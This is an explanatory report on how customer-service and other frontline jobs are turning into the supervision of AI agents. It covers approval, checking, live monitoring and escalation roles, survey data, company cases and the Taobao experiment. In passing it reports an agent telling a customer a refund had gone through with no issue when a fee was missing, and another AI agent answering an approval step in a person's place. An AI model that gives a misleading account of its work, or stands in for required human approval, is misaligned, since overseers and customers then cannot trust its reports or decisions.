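# Turning frontline jobs into the supervision of AI agents

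## What changes when a worker supervises AI agents?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task over several steps and takes actions, such as issuing a refund, without a person directing each step. Companies have begun to give these agents the routine part of frontline jobs, which are non-managerial jobs that involve delivering a service or processing individual cases, such as customer service, claims handling and translation. Employees who keep these jobs do less of the routine work themselves. They review what the agents produce and settle the exceptions, which are cases an agent can't or isn't allowed to decide. Transferring a case from an agent to a person is called an escalation.

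The word "agent" can mislead because call centres have long used it for their human staff. "Representative" is the safer word for the person.

### One refund, before and after

When a customer's new lamp arrives cracked and the customer wants a refund, a representative on a support desk without AI agents reads the complaint, asks for the order number, finds the order and compares the purchase date with the return policy. The representative then looks at a photo of the damage, decides whether it justifies a refund, works out the amount, sends the money through the payment system, tells the customer and writes a note on the account. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' official description of the occupation, *What Customer Service Representatives Do*, lists the same kinds of tasks. It also includes referring customers to supervisors or more experienced employees, which is how representatives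 passed on difficult cases.

The makers of Fin, an AI agent for customer service, publish a sample procedure for the same request. The agent asks for the order number and looks up the order in the shop's system. Fixed code checks whether the purchase falls within the return window, for example thirty days. The customer describes or photographs the damage, and image-analysis software can assess the picture. If the refund is below the company's limit ($100 in the sample), the agent pays it. Above the limit, the agent gathers the same information and passes the case to a representative.

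A refund request for a $60 lamp therefore never reaches a person, while one for a $180 lamp arrives with most of the old steps already complete. The representative no longer does the searching, the date check or the arithmetic, and no longer gets the small, easy refunds that used to come between hard ones. The representative still talks with the customer, uses discretion in odd cases and has the unpleasant task of explaining refusals. The new work is reading the agent's summary and judging whether it is right, for example whether the software mistook a shadow for a crack. The representative has to decide on evidence that the agent collected, and may first have to calm a customer who has spent ten minutes getting nowhere with it.

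A setting determines whether a person sees a small refund. The payments company Stripe lets businesses give an AI agent its own labelled credentials. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, every refund started with those credentials needs human approval by default, but the business can add an amount threshold or delete the rule. Under the default, someone has to approve even a refund for a $60 lamp, so their day looks quite different from that of a colleague who sees only large refunds.

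### Four roles behind "human in the loop"

Companies usually describe all of this as keeping a "human in the loop". Strictly, the phrase means that a person must approve, correct or decide before an AI action takes effect, but people commonly use it much more loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this looser usage to separate traditions that have merged: in aviation the human prevents accidents, in debates on autonomous weapons the human authorises the consequential act, and in machine learning the human's responses help to train the model. Laws such as the EU's AI Act add a duty of oversight for high-risk systems. On a support desk, the phrase can cover at least four jobs, which differ in what the worker sees and decides and in what the employer measures.

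**Approving an action before it happens.** Perrott's *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* describes how this works in Intercom, the help desk software that the AI agent Fin connects to. At a step that the company has marked, the agent pauses and a card headed "Fin requires your decision" appears in a representative's inbox or in the chat program Slack. The card shows a question written in advance and can include customer data such as the current plan or billing date. The approver fills in a few fields, often a yes or no and a reason, and the agent carries on. The approver can also take over the conversation, which stops the agent. Approvers can work outside support. The launch note, Fin's *Procedures* (2026), gives the example of a finance manager who approves a refund from Slack. According to the note, another AI agent can also answer in the person's place, so a "human in the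 loop" step does not guarantee that a human makes the decision.

The product measures an approver's speed only loosely and doesn't measure whether their decisions are correct. Support departments normally hold staff to response-time targets, but under the settings Intercom recommends, the timers for those targets don't run while an approval is pending. A separate timer runs, and if nobody answers before it expires, the agent withdraws and the case goes to a team. Intercom keeps the approver's answer in the conversation and Stripe logs each approval and denial, but these records don't show whether the decisions were right. The standalone version of Fin provides no reports on individual decisions and leaves that record to the customer's own system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a framework that sorts agents by the role left to the user, lists "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved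 design problems of the approver's role.

**Checking finished output.** A person looks for mistakes in work the agent has completed. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) simulated this job in four workshops with computer scientists and psychologists. Participants received a sample solution and 82 student test answers graded by a language model. They had twenty minutes to check the grading, or just under fifteen seconds an answer. Unlike an approver, who is asked a question, they had to work out for themselves where to look. Many went through every answer and found that approach ineffective and frustrating. Others focused on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer they expected the model to grade badly.

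An employer can easily count how many items a checker clears in an hour. Counting the errors the checker missed is harder, because someone has to examine the same items again.

**Watching several agents live.** *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, introduced this role on its shopping platform Taobao in 2024. Alibaba let agents attempt standard chats and still sent the rest straight to people. Each chat that an agent handled had a designated worker, who could follow it on a dedicated screen and remained responsible for finishing it. Nobody can read every conversation at once, so monitoring software also flagged chats that seemed likely to fail, either because the problem exceeded the agent's abilities or because the customer was getting annoyed. The worker could wait for a flag or step in earlier.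 The same worker also answered other customers directly. Workers in the study, including those without an agent, had on average about three chats open at a time.

Taobao's customer service workers were remote gig workers on piece rates. Alibaba multiplied the rate by a quality bonus for chats that workers handled entirely themselves, but paid by volume for chats in the AI agent's category, whether the agent or the worker resolved the problem. Workers therefore earned nothing extra on a chat for the effort of stepping in.

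A Taobao worker still has more power than the "observer" in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who can only read activity logs and press an emergency stop.

**Taking over escalated cases.** The agent stops and a worker finishes the job. The worker sees the conversation so far and, if the handover works well, a summary of what the agent tried, what the customer replied and what the company's systems returned. The worker decides the whole case, as they did before agents were introduced, and the old performance measures apply again. Intercom's response-time clocks, which stay off during an approval, start when a representative takes over. Alibaba asks customers to rate each chat out of five and records whether they come back with the same issue within seven days. A representative who takes over an angry customer's case may therefore receive the rating for a conversation that the agent handled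 badly.

One support desk can use several of these roles. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for exchanging work between people and agents, describes an imagined software company where junior staff clear a queue of replies drafted by an agent, specialists take the escalations and a senior reviewer decides on large refunds. At the change of shift, the outgoing lead warns the next one that staff have tagged replies three times that night for quoting the wrong policy. Tracking an agent's recurring behavior is a new duty for representatives.

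### Supervisory control

Engineers studied this kind of work for decades before language models existed, under the name supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, applies the term to everything a person does when overseeing a complex, partly automatic process through a computer. Sheridan and Hennessy had aircraft, power stations, undersea vehicles and factory robots in mind. The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the manager gets a summary back. Their simplest example of supervisory control is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that stops the doors from closing automatically.

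Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. In a short note, *Automation*, Sheridan counts diagnosing problems as a separate function.

In the lamp example, planning means setting the refund policy and the $100 limit, and instructing means writing the agent's procedure. Fin's guide suggests that a support operations manager can write the procedure, then test and revise it. That leaves the representative with monitoring and intervening, and perhaps some of the diagnosis. In the engineering model, by contrast, one supervisor carries out the whole cycle. A representative who notices that the agent keeps misreading photos of glass may have no way to correct it except to tell someone.

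Sheridan and Hennessy argue in the 1984 report that a supervisor's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. A supervisor who doesn't trust the system spends extra time checking its work, and past some point prefers to do the task by hand. On a support desk, that would mean reopening every order in the shop's system, so the agent would save little time.

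### Automation changes the work that people do

Cognitive systems engineering, a research field that grew out of safety science in the early 1980s, takes the argument further. According to Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the field's big idea is that new automation changes the nature of human work, giving people some new work rather than just less of the old. Hochstein's example is from a technology company, not frontline work. Employees at the AI developer Anthropic now write specifications for groups of agents and sort the agents' requests for attention. In the infrastructure group, such coordination takes an estimated 29% of working time.

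The claim is an objection to designing jobs by listing what machines and people each do better and dividing the tasks accordingly. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject that method because automation forces people to adapt their skills and routines, which a list of tasks does not capture. In the refund example, a planner would give the order search to the agent. But a representative who searched for the order might have noticed that this was the customer's third broken lamp since March and known to ask about the packaging.

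Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, compare the promised benefits of automation with what people have experienced. Designers promise to free workers from tasks, but workers get new mental tasks, often at the wrong moment. Designers also expect the job to require less knowledge, but workers need new knowledge and lose the context for decisions. They also cite the "law of stretched systems", by which organisations use any improvement to raise the intensity and tempo of work. If that holds for support desks, the time an AI agent saves will not make shifts calmer.

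These generalisations come from other settings, notably military systems and space missions. They are a good reason to check whether supervising AI agents creates new work on a support desk, but they cannot establish how much it creates or whether representatives would mind.

Four terms from research on automation describe what may go wrong in these roles.

- Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An approver with this bias pays for the lamp although the photo shows no crack.
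- The vigilance decrement is the fall in a person's detection of rare signals as the time spent watching for them grows. It matters most to someone who watches chats that nearly always go well.
- Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A representative who takes over in mid-conversation needs it immediately.
- Deskilling has two senses: the removal of skilled tasks from a job, and the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A company can remove the tasks in a day, while the loss of ability, a central worry of Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", takes longer.

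### Interesting work or dull checking?

Employers and their suppliers mostly present the change as good for staff, saying that AI agents will handle the repetitive requests and leave people the ones that need judgement. In *AI could reduce call centre job churn*, Von Maltitz (2026), chief executive of the contact-centre company 1Stream, writes that young South Africans starting in contact-centre work need not face its usual staff turnover and mental health burdens. *Replacing Tasks, Not Roles*, CMSWire's announcement of a web seminar with the software vendor NiCE, offers human staff the prospect of "higher-value agent work", but also warns managers that the work reaching those staff is getting harder. Both sources are industry publicity and provide no evidence about how the jobs turn out.

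Critics predict that supervising agents will be tedious and that the work agents leave to people will be exhausting. Faas and colleagues warn that long periods of monitoring can make a role monotonous, stressful or remote from the worker's expertise. Mitchell and colleagues quote a description of the approval loop as "stultifying", though that complaint comes from people who oversee coding agents. Whitehead (2026), in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*, cites leaders of the outsourcing industry itself, who say that AI takes the routine calls and people get harder problems that take longer.

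Tedium is mainly a risk for workers who approve, check and watch, while the hard cases go to whoever takes the escalations. One representative could face both in a single afternoon. The hard cases are also the interesting work that employers have in mind. How workers experience them will depend a good deal on how much time and authority they have to handle them.

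## How far has the change gone?

As of late 2026, most customer service departments use AI in some form and most have changed what their representatives do, but only about one in five has cut staff because of AI. The number of people who now supervise AI agents is harder to establish because the large surveys measure related things, such as companies' use of AI, their staff numbers and the time workers spend correcting AI output.

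### Customer service

Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 321 managers in charge of customer service in autumn 2025 and 275 in July and August 2026. In the first survey, 20% had reduced the number of representatives because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and served more customers (Gartner, 2025). *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the share with cuts was 21% in the second survey, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with samples of this size.

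Other answers changed more. In autumn 2025, a quarter of departments had stopped replacing people who left, according to the trade news site CX Dive. By summer 2026, 45% had a hiring freeze. The share of departments hiring AI specialists, such as conversation designers and automation analysts, rose from 42% to more than half. These specialists, rather than the representatives, do much of the planning and instructing of the AI agents.

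The 20% figure may understate how far departments have shrunk. In further results from the autumn survey, Gartner (2026) reports that 63% of leaders were gradually reducing frontline staff by not replacing leavers. That is hard to reconcile with the 20% figure unless many leaders were describing a policy that had barely begun, or did not attribute the empty posts to AI. Another 31% had made or were planning layoffs up to early 2027. Companies that cut staff because of AI lost an average of 16.7% of their representatives over eighteen months. That loss comes to about 3.5% when spread evenly over all the departments in the summer survey.

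Changes to the work are much more common than cuts. In the autumn survey, 85% of leaders were adding tasks to frontline roles. In the summer survey, 71% were moving representatives into different roles within customer service. Some of these tasks and roles are in sales or customer retention, and Gartner does not say what share involve checking an AI agent.

According to a second-hand report in Outsource Accelerator's *AI not replacing customer service jobs*, Gartner's autumn survey found that 74% of organisations had at least one use of AI in customer service. That use could be software that summarises calls for a representative, so the share with AI agents that settle cases was probably well below 74%.

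Many of these departments reorganised before they knew whether the technology would pay. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of the leaders in the summer survey had got the return they expected from AI. Gartner's Emily Potosky told CX Dive that companies that laid people off over AI had mostly done so to free up money for AI investment, hoping it would succeed later. *CIOs unprepared for agentic workforce shift* (Torres, 2026) reports that only 4% of technology leaders have plans to redesign roles for a workforce of people and agents.

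### Banks, insurers and other offices

Outside customer service, the figures are broader and less informative about particular jobs. For *AI at Work* (2026), BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 11,749 white-collar workers at companies with at least $100 million in revenue. Among those who use AI several times a week, 30% report that their organisation has integrated agents into its workflows, up from 13% a year earlier. Another 50% report experiments such as pilots. The share across all workplaces is probably lower, because BCG put this question only to these regular users.

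In BCG's survey, 47% of respondents agree that their role has shifted from doing the work towards managing and directing AI, and 52% say they spend more time reviewing and correcting AI output. AI has also taken over simpler tasks and left them with complex, high-stakes ones, according to 67%. These figures come closest to measuring supervision, but only about a third of respondents are frontline employees, which BCG defines as office workers without managerial duties. The 47% can therefore include a marketing director who has an agent draft reports as well as a claims handler.

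According to BCG, 83% of frontline employees in finance use AI at least several times a week, as do 76% in compliance and risk management and 72% in administrative and clerical work. Many people who process payments in a bank or check documents for an insurer work in these functions. The figures indicate that AI has reached such offices, but they also include people who regularly ask a chatbot to tidy up emails. BCG gives no separate results for claims handlers or translators. Translators were doing similar work before AI agents existed, correcting machine translations in a job the trade calls post-editing.

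An organisation can have agents without using them throughout its business. Gartner found that 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach.

### Six hours a week of checking and correcting

The most widely quoted estimate of the time workers spend supervising AI comes from the Work AI Institute, a research group sponsored by the software company Glean. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) describes the institute's survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who work mainly at a screen. They reported spending 6.4 hours a week giving AI context, checking its output and correcting it. That was 37% of their time with AI, which implies a total of just over 17 hours a week. They spent another 36% producing work with AI, and the rest learning tools and building agents.

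Less than two thirds of the 6.4 hours resembles a reviewer's work. According to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, workers spent 2.2 hours supervising output and 1.7 debugging mistakes. They spent another 2.3 hours supplying context, such as telling the software which of several forecasts was final. A support representative would rarely do that, because someone else has already connected the agent to the order system and written its procedure.

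Glean sells workplace AI that draws on a company's own documents and data for context, so a finding that missing context wastes workers' time suits its business. The hours are also self-reported. The same workers estimated that AI saved them about eleven hours a week, and it is unclear whether they had already subtracted the time they spent checking.

The survey gives stronger support for the claim that reviewing AI output has become an ordinary part of office work than for the exact figure of 6.4 hours. Much of this work seems to be unplanned. Paul Leonardi, a professor of technology management and co-author of the study, argues in the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* that companies expect ordinary staff to manage AI tools without allowing for the work this takes. Workers also skip some of the checking, and 41% admitted that they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they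 could not explain.

### Are call centres shrinking or growing?

Two sets of employment figures seem to contradict each other. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call centre headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any of the previous 62 quarters on record. Yet Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (*Fortune*, August 2026) reports that call centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million.

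Geography partly explains how call centre jobs can decline worldwide while growing in the Philippines. Revelio Labs finds that the decline began in high-income countries, and when work moves from the United States to Manila, the US count falls and the Philippine count rises. If the Philippines had 20 of every 100 call centre jobs in the world and gained two, while all other countries together lost seven, the world total would fall by 5% even though the Philippine total grew by 10%.

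The periods also differ, as only the last two years of the decade in the Philippine figures overlap with the decline that Revelio Labs describes. Most of that decade came before companies had AI agents, so the doubling is weak evidence of how agents affect employment.

Geography and timing don't fully explain the conflict. Revelio Labs also finds that call centres in middle-income countries, a group that includes the Philippines, have stalled or declined since ChatGPT launched, while other white-collar work there kept growing. The sources may also be counting different jobs. The Philippine figure originally came from the country's trade association for IT and business process outsourcing, an industry that also includes IT support and back-office processing. If the 2 million includes those jobs, the total could have kept rising even if telephone work did not grow.

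Neither source establishes how much AI contributed to these trends. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who drew attention to the Philippine data, argues that AI makes each call cheaper, so companies buy more of them. That is possible, but the growth was under way long before then. Slok also points to Philippine unemployment, which fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026, but 2021 was a pandemic year. Revelio Labs says only that the decline coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

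Headcounts are a poor guide to how many workers supervise AI agents, because a representative who starts reviewing an agent's refunds but keeps the same job title looks unchanged in the data. Revelio Labs can follow people who change jobs. In middle-income countries, only 10.8% of them move up to technical support, customer success, or software and data roles, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

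### Klarna and Salesforce

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, became the best-known case. In 2024 it announced that its AI agent could do the work of 700 representatives, and it paused hiring and laid off customer service workers, according to CX Dive. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had fallen as a result (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting representatives again so that customers could always reach a person.

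Klarna kept using AI after this change, though press accounts often treat it as a company abandoning the technology. It also kept its policy of not replacing employees who left, with an exception for freelance representatives. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes the new arrangement as a pilot in which people log in from home, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped that they would eventually replace the few thousand representatives whom Klarna employed through outsourcing firms. The AI's share of the work seems to have grown. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna put the AI's output at the equivalent of more than 850 full-time representatives. Klarna hired the new people to talk to customers, which Siemiatkowski called a "VIP" service, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they were to check the AI.

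Salesforce is a clearer example of people moving into supervision, but a less independent one, because it sells the AI agents it used. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads" (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). Salesforce later attributed the smaller team to attrition and redeployment. It reports moving "hundreds" of support engineers to other work, so most of the reduction of 4,000 came from unfilled posts and departures, which it does not itemise.

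Some of those engineers joined a team that evaluates the quality of the agents' answers and conversations. Its manager needed to double the team and recruited from the support organisation, whose staff knew the products. This is the checker's role from the refund desk, turned into a specialist job. Others took jobs that had little to do with supervising AI. A second Salesforce article profiles a support engineer who now handles contract renewals and had to learn about pricing and revenue targets instead of database queries. Salesforce's figures also give an idea of how much work remains for people. The agents handled 2.6 million conversations and resolved 63% of them, leaving roughly 960,000 unresolved. Some of those customers will have reached a person and some will have given up.

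### A lasting job or a stage?

Gartner's forecasts seem to favour a lasting role for people, but the survey evidence for them is uncertain. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. In October, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 companies would rehire 30% of the employees they had replaced with AI. In the summer survey, 7% of leaders had rehired after earlier reductions and 11% planned to, which Gartner interprets as early support. However, Gibson, who reported the survey, does not specify that AI caused those reductions. If all of the 7% were among the 21% that had cut staff because of AI, a third of those companies would already have rehired.

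The forecasts concern people who serve customers. Potosky expects the rehired staff to do exactly the work they did before, and most service leaders to reduce headcount over time because staff are their biggest cost.

The need for supervision depends on how many cases the agents can't finish or companies won't let them finish. Approval is the easiest role to remove. If a company trusts its agent with refunds of up to $100, it can raise the limit to $200 in the settings, and the refund for a $180 lamp no longer needs a representative's approval. The company has more reason to raise the limit with each month of good results.

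Escalations shrink more slowly, since growing demand can offset better agents. At Salesforce's resolution rate, 10,000 requests leave 3,700 unresolved. Slok's argument about cheaper calls implies that volume will grow, but if the resolution rate rose to 80%, volume would have to grow by 85%, to 18,500 requests, to leave as many unresolved. Klarna's rise from 700 to more than 850 full-time equivalents could reflect harder cases or more customers.

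Evaluation has better prospects, because a company that hands more cases to AI agents has more reason to find out whether they went well. It also needs fewer people, because a team can judge an agent from a sample, which doesn't have to double when the number of conversations does. Other software can do part of the judging.

In BCG's survey, 52% of frontline employees think agents could do at least half of their job within three years. People are poor judges of how their work will change, but this expectation matches employers' incentives. Companies will probably keep some supervisors for many years but need fewer of them per thousand cases. A representative who becomes a supervisor now will likely spend the day on the cases that the employer is trying to automate next.

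## What work is left once agents take the routine cases?

When AI agents take the routine cases, representatives handle fewer cases but spend longer on each, so their total work falls proportionally less than the number of cases. Some cases reach them only after an AI agent has tried and failed, and by then the customer may be angry.

### Why 60% fewer calls can mean 30% less work

Suppose a call centre handles 100,000 calls a month, averaging six minutes each, and an AI agent takes over 60% of them. ICMI's *AI Took the Easy Calls. Now Your Best Agents Are Leaving*, an article on a trade site for contact centres (the "agents" in the title are people), uses this example to warn managers against cutting staff in proportion to calls. The amount of work that disappears depends on how long the automated calls used to take. If they averaged three minutes, the sum looks like this:

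| | Calls a month | Average length | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls before the change | 100,000 | 6 minutes | 600,000 minutes |
| The AI agent's calls | 60,000 | 3 minutes | 180,000 minutes |
| The representatives' calls | 40,000 | 10.5 minutes | 420,000 minutes |

The representatives' work falls by 30%. Their average call gets longer even if nobody slows down and no individual call becomes harder, because the agent now takes the short calls. The fall in work equals the share of calls that the agent takes multiplied by the average length of those calls relative to the old average (here 0.6 × 3/6). If the agent's calls averaged five minutes, the representatives' work would fall by half and their remaining calls would average seven and a half minutes.

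ICMI makes the opposite error when it concludes that the amount of work hasn't decreased. In this example, that would be true only if the remaining calls averaged fifteen minutes.

When agents take 60% of calls but only 30% of talking time, the need for staff falls by about 30%, not 60%. Suppose 100 representatives each spent 100 hours a month talking to customers before agents took any calls. The remaining calls would need 70 representatives at the same pace. If a manager based staffing on the number of calls and kept only 40, each would have to talk for 175 hours a month, which is more than a forty-hour week provides. Even 70 may be slightly too few to keep waiting times down, since people on long calls become free less often. By the same calculation, the average cut of 16.7% that Gibson reported would be justified if agents had taken a third of the calls and those calls had been half the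 usual length.

Targets for call length go wrong in the same way. A representative who used to finish ten calls an hour now finishes fewer than six, and can meet the old six-minute target only by cutting calls short. If pay per call stayed the same, hourly earnings would fall by 43%.

ICMI advises managers that a rising average handling time may mean the AI agent is filtering out simple work. It could equally mean that the agent hands cases over badly and representatives have to start again. Managers can check by comparing calls of the same kind before and after the agent was introduced. For example, if calls about damaged goods still take ten minutes, the new mix of cases explains the rise, but if they now take thirteen, there is another problem, such as poor handovers.

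### Some exceptions are easy

Supermarkets went through a version of this change with self-checkout. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on employment, uses self-checkout machines as an example of technology that easily replaces workers, but shops usually keep an attendant near them. Instead of scanning the shopping, the attendant checks the age of people buying alcohol, clears the alarm when the scales register an unexpected weight, and helps when a barcode won't scan. One attendant often does this for several machines at once.

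Few of these exceptions are difficult. An age check on a customer with grey hair takes a couple of seconds, but the shop doesn't let the machine do it. If a support desk's agent can only approve refunds up to $100, a representative has to review the photo of a $180 lamp in two pieces, although anyone could decide the case at a glance. Strict limits therefore leave staff with plenty of easy cases, and the mix gets harder as a company trusts its agent more.

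A self-checkout attendant has two advantages over a representative who supervises an AI agent: the machine stops as soon as a problem occurs, and the evidence is in the bagging area. The representative has to reconstruct the problem from a written record, and the agent may have continued for some time after it should have stopped.

### What happened when Taobao's workers took over

Alibaba tested an AI agent on routine chats in a randomised experiment in August 2024 with 647 of Taobao's customer service workers. According to Wang and colleagues, the company used employee numbers to assign 302 of them to work with the agent and 345 to work without it. For the first two weeks of the month, both groups answered all their customers themselves. From 15 to 31 August, the first group supervised the agent on standard chats that Alibaba considered suitable for it and answered all other customers themselves.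 The researchers then compared how each group's results had changed. Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the data were suitable for the agent.

The agent identified the customer's problem from the order and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions and applied Alibaba's standard procedures. The monitoring software raised an alarm if a request seemed to be more than the agent could handle or the customer sounded frustrated.

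Even on chats Alibaba had selected as suitable, the agent finished only 35% without help. Workers took over 44% after an alarm about the agent's abilities, 9% after an alarm about the customer's mood, and the remaining 12% on their own judgement. Of the chats the agent finished alone, 73% were about payment and only 3% were about after-sales problems, though after-sales problems made up nearly half of all the issues customers brought to these workers. The agent used 2024 technology, so a newer one would probably finish more.

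Across all chats, the agent shortened chats by about 3% on average and made no clear difference to ratings or to how often customers came back with the same problem. Chats suitable for the agent became about 15% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. On the chats that workers still handled from start to finish, ratings rose by 0.09 and length fell by about 2%. Workers with an agent switched away from these chats slightly less often, so they seem to have given them some of the attention that the agent freed.

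To see when a takeover helped, the researchers matched each chat that began with the agent to a similar one handled by a worker without an agent. The matching criteria included the kind of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's record. The differences within these pairs were as follows, with the paper's logarithmic figures for length converted to percentages.

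| How the chat went | Length | Customers who came back within seven days | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| The worker stepped in before an alarm | 10% longer | 3 percentage points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Alarm about the agent's abilities | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Alarm about the customer's mood | 50% longer | 6 percentage points more | 0.93 lower |

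Workers could rescue a chat when the only problem was that the agent couldn't handle the request. These customers waited longer but gave the same ratings as customers who dealt with a person throughout. When workers stepped in after an alarm about the customer's mood, they usually couldn't repair the damage.

These customers grew more frustrated during the chat, but they were not noticeably angrier than others at the start. Their first messages scored 1.73 on a five-point scale of negative feeling, compared with 1.67 for the matched customers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The alarm tended to come late, much later than the other two kinds of takeover.

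Workers also put less effort into these chats. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after an alarm about mood, compared with 10.0 after an alarm about abilities. They took the initiative, for example by explaining something before the customer asked, in 44% of chats, compared with 58%. They asked fewer useful questions and offered vaguer solutions, but showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on customers they thought they couldn't win back, and compare this to learned helplessness, the passivity that follows repeated failure. This is plausible, but the differences are fairly small, and customers who had lost patience may also have given workers less to respond to. Alibaba paid no quality bonus on these chats, which didn't encourage effort, but this was true of every kind of takeover, so it can't by itself explain why effort was lowest here.

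The comparison probably exaggerates the harm in the last row of the table. Mood alarms flag chats that have already gone badly, while the matched chats include many that went well. Some of the angry customers would have become angry even if a person had handled the chat. The fall of 0.41 across all suitable chats doesn't have this problem because it relies on the random assignment of workers.

Well over half of that fall in ratings came from chats that the agent finished without a human taking over, if each group's change is weighted by its size. Those customers didn't come back more often than others, so the agent had apparently solved their problems. Wang and colleagues suspect that the customers disliked how it communicated. A company that reviewed only its escalations would miss these customers.

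The experiment is good evidence about handovers but provides little evidence about a job made up only of handovers. About 94% of the chats were outside the agent's remit, and the mix of problems barely changed. Nobody in the experiment spent a whole day on cases that an agent had failed to finish.

### A handover, step by step

One chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce shows how a worker takes over from an agent. A customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The agent first guessed that the question was about a closed transaction, then apologised when the customer explained the missing money. When the customer sent a screenshot of the refund, the agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker then took over, asked the customer to confirm the order number, and found that the refund request had left out a service fee. The worker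 refunded the rest, and the customer was delighted.

A rule, such as a refund limit, can transfer a case from the agent to a worker at a known point, before the customer has wasted any time. An alarm about the agent's abilities depends on software detecting that the request is beyond what the agent can handle. Customers can also ask for a person, and a worker who is watching can step in. An alarm about the customer's mood tends to come last, because it can't go off until the customer sounds annoyed.

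Next, the case has to reach the worker with enough information to continue. In the refund chat, the worker asked the customer to confirm the order number even though the agent had access to the order. Gartner analyst Jonathan Schmidt told Customer Experience Dive that representatives may have customer data, scripts and prompts but no clear sign of what matters in the case. Many also have to search several systems that don't share data. In Schmidt's view, badly designed AI passes the complexity on to the representative.

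A summary can leave out important information. In the example, "Refund processed, no issue found" would have accurately described what the agent did but hidden the customer's complaint. The worker therefore has to check the agent's conclusion, not just read it. Someone with three chats open has to do this while other customers wait.

On the telephone, agents can also fail to understand speech. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (the Taobao paper) and *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), on controlling customer service agents, both cite a field experiment in which voice AI could reduce complaints, but speech recognition failures led to more complaints and more requests for a person. The second paper also cites research showing that some people avoid chatbots because they are reluctant to start with a channel that may later transfer them. If a company handles these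 transfers poorly, customers may therefore ask for a person immediately, even when the agent could have solved their problem.

The longer the agent continues before handing a conversation to a worker, the fewer options the worker has. A customer will probably answer a worker's question after two exchanges with the agent, but after eight, the customer may have already answered it twice and heard two apologies.

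The customer bears most of the extra time. In the Taobao experiment, workers handled about 65% of the exchanges in a chat after an alarm about abilities and 43% after an alarm about mood. Even in the longest chats, they may have spent less time than if they had handled the whole conversation. A late handover can therefore look efficient in the staffing figures, but ratings were lower and six more customers per hundred came back within a week, each needing another chat.

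One drawback of stepping in at the first sign of trouble is that workers will also take over some chats that the agent would have finished. When Taobao's workers stepped in before an alarm, ratings still fell by about half a point, so acting early limited the damage but did not eliminate it.

### Screened customers and weaker salespeople

*When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that tested what happens when nearly all the routine work disappears. At a telemarketing company that sold credit cards, a scripted voice bot, much simpler than a present-day AI agent, called people and passed those who were interested to a salesperson. In the comparison group, salespeople made the first calls themselves.

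Temple University's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025), a short summary of the study, reports that the company randomly assigned 3,144 potential customers to the two arrangements and divided 40 salespeople into more skilled and less skilled halves. The researchers measured creativity by the share of questions outside the bot's training that a salesperson answered successfully. Salespeople with the bot answered 2.33 times as many of these questions and sold nearly twice as many cards.

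The more skilled salespeople gained most. In interviews with 28 employees, this group said the new work was harder but were pleased with it, and some wrote new sales scripts. Their less skilled colleagues now spoke mainly to serious customers with serious objections, which they struggled to answer. They said they were nervous and their morale was low, and many didn't want the company to expand its use of AI.

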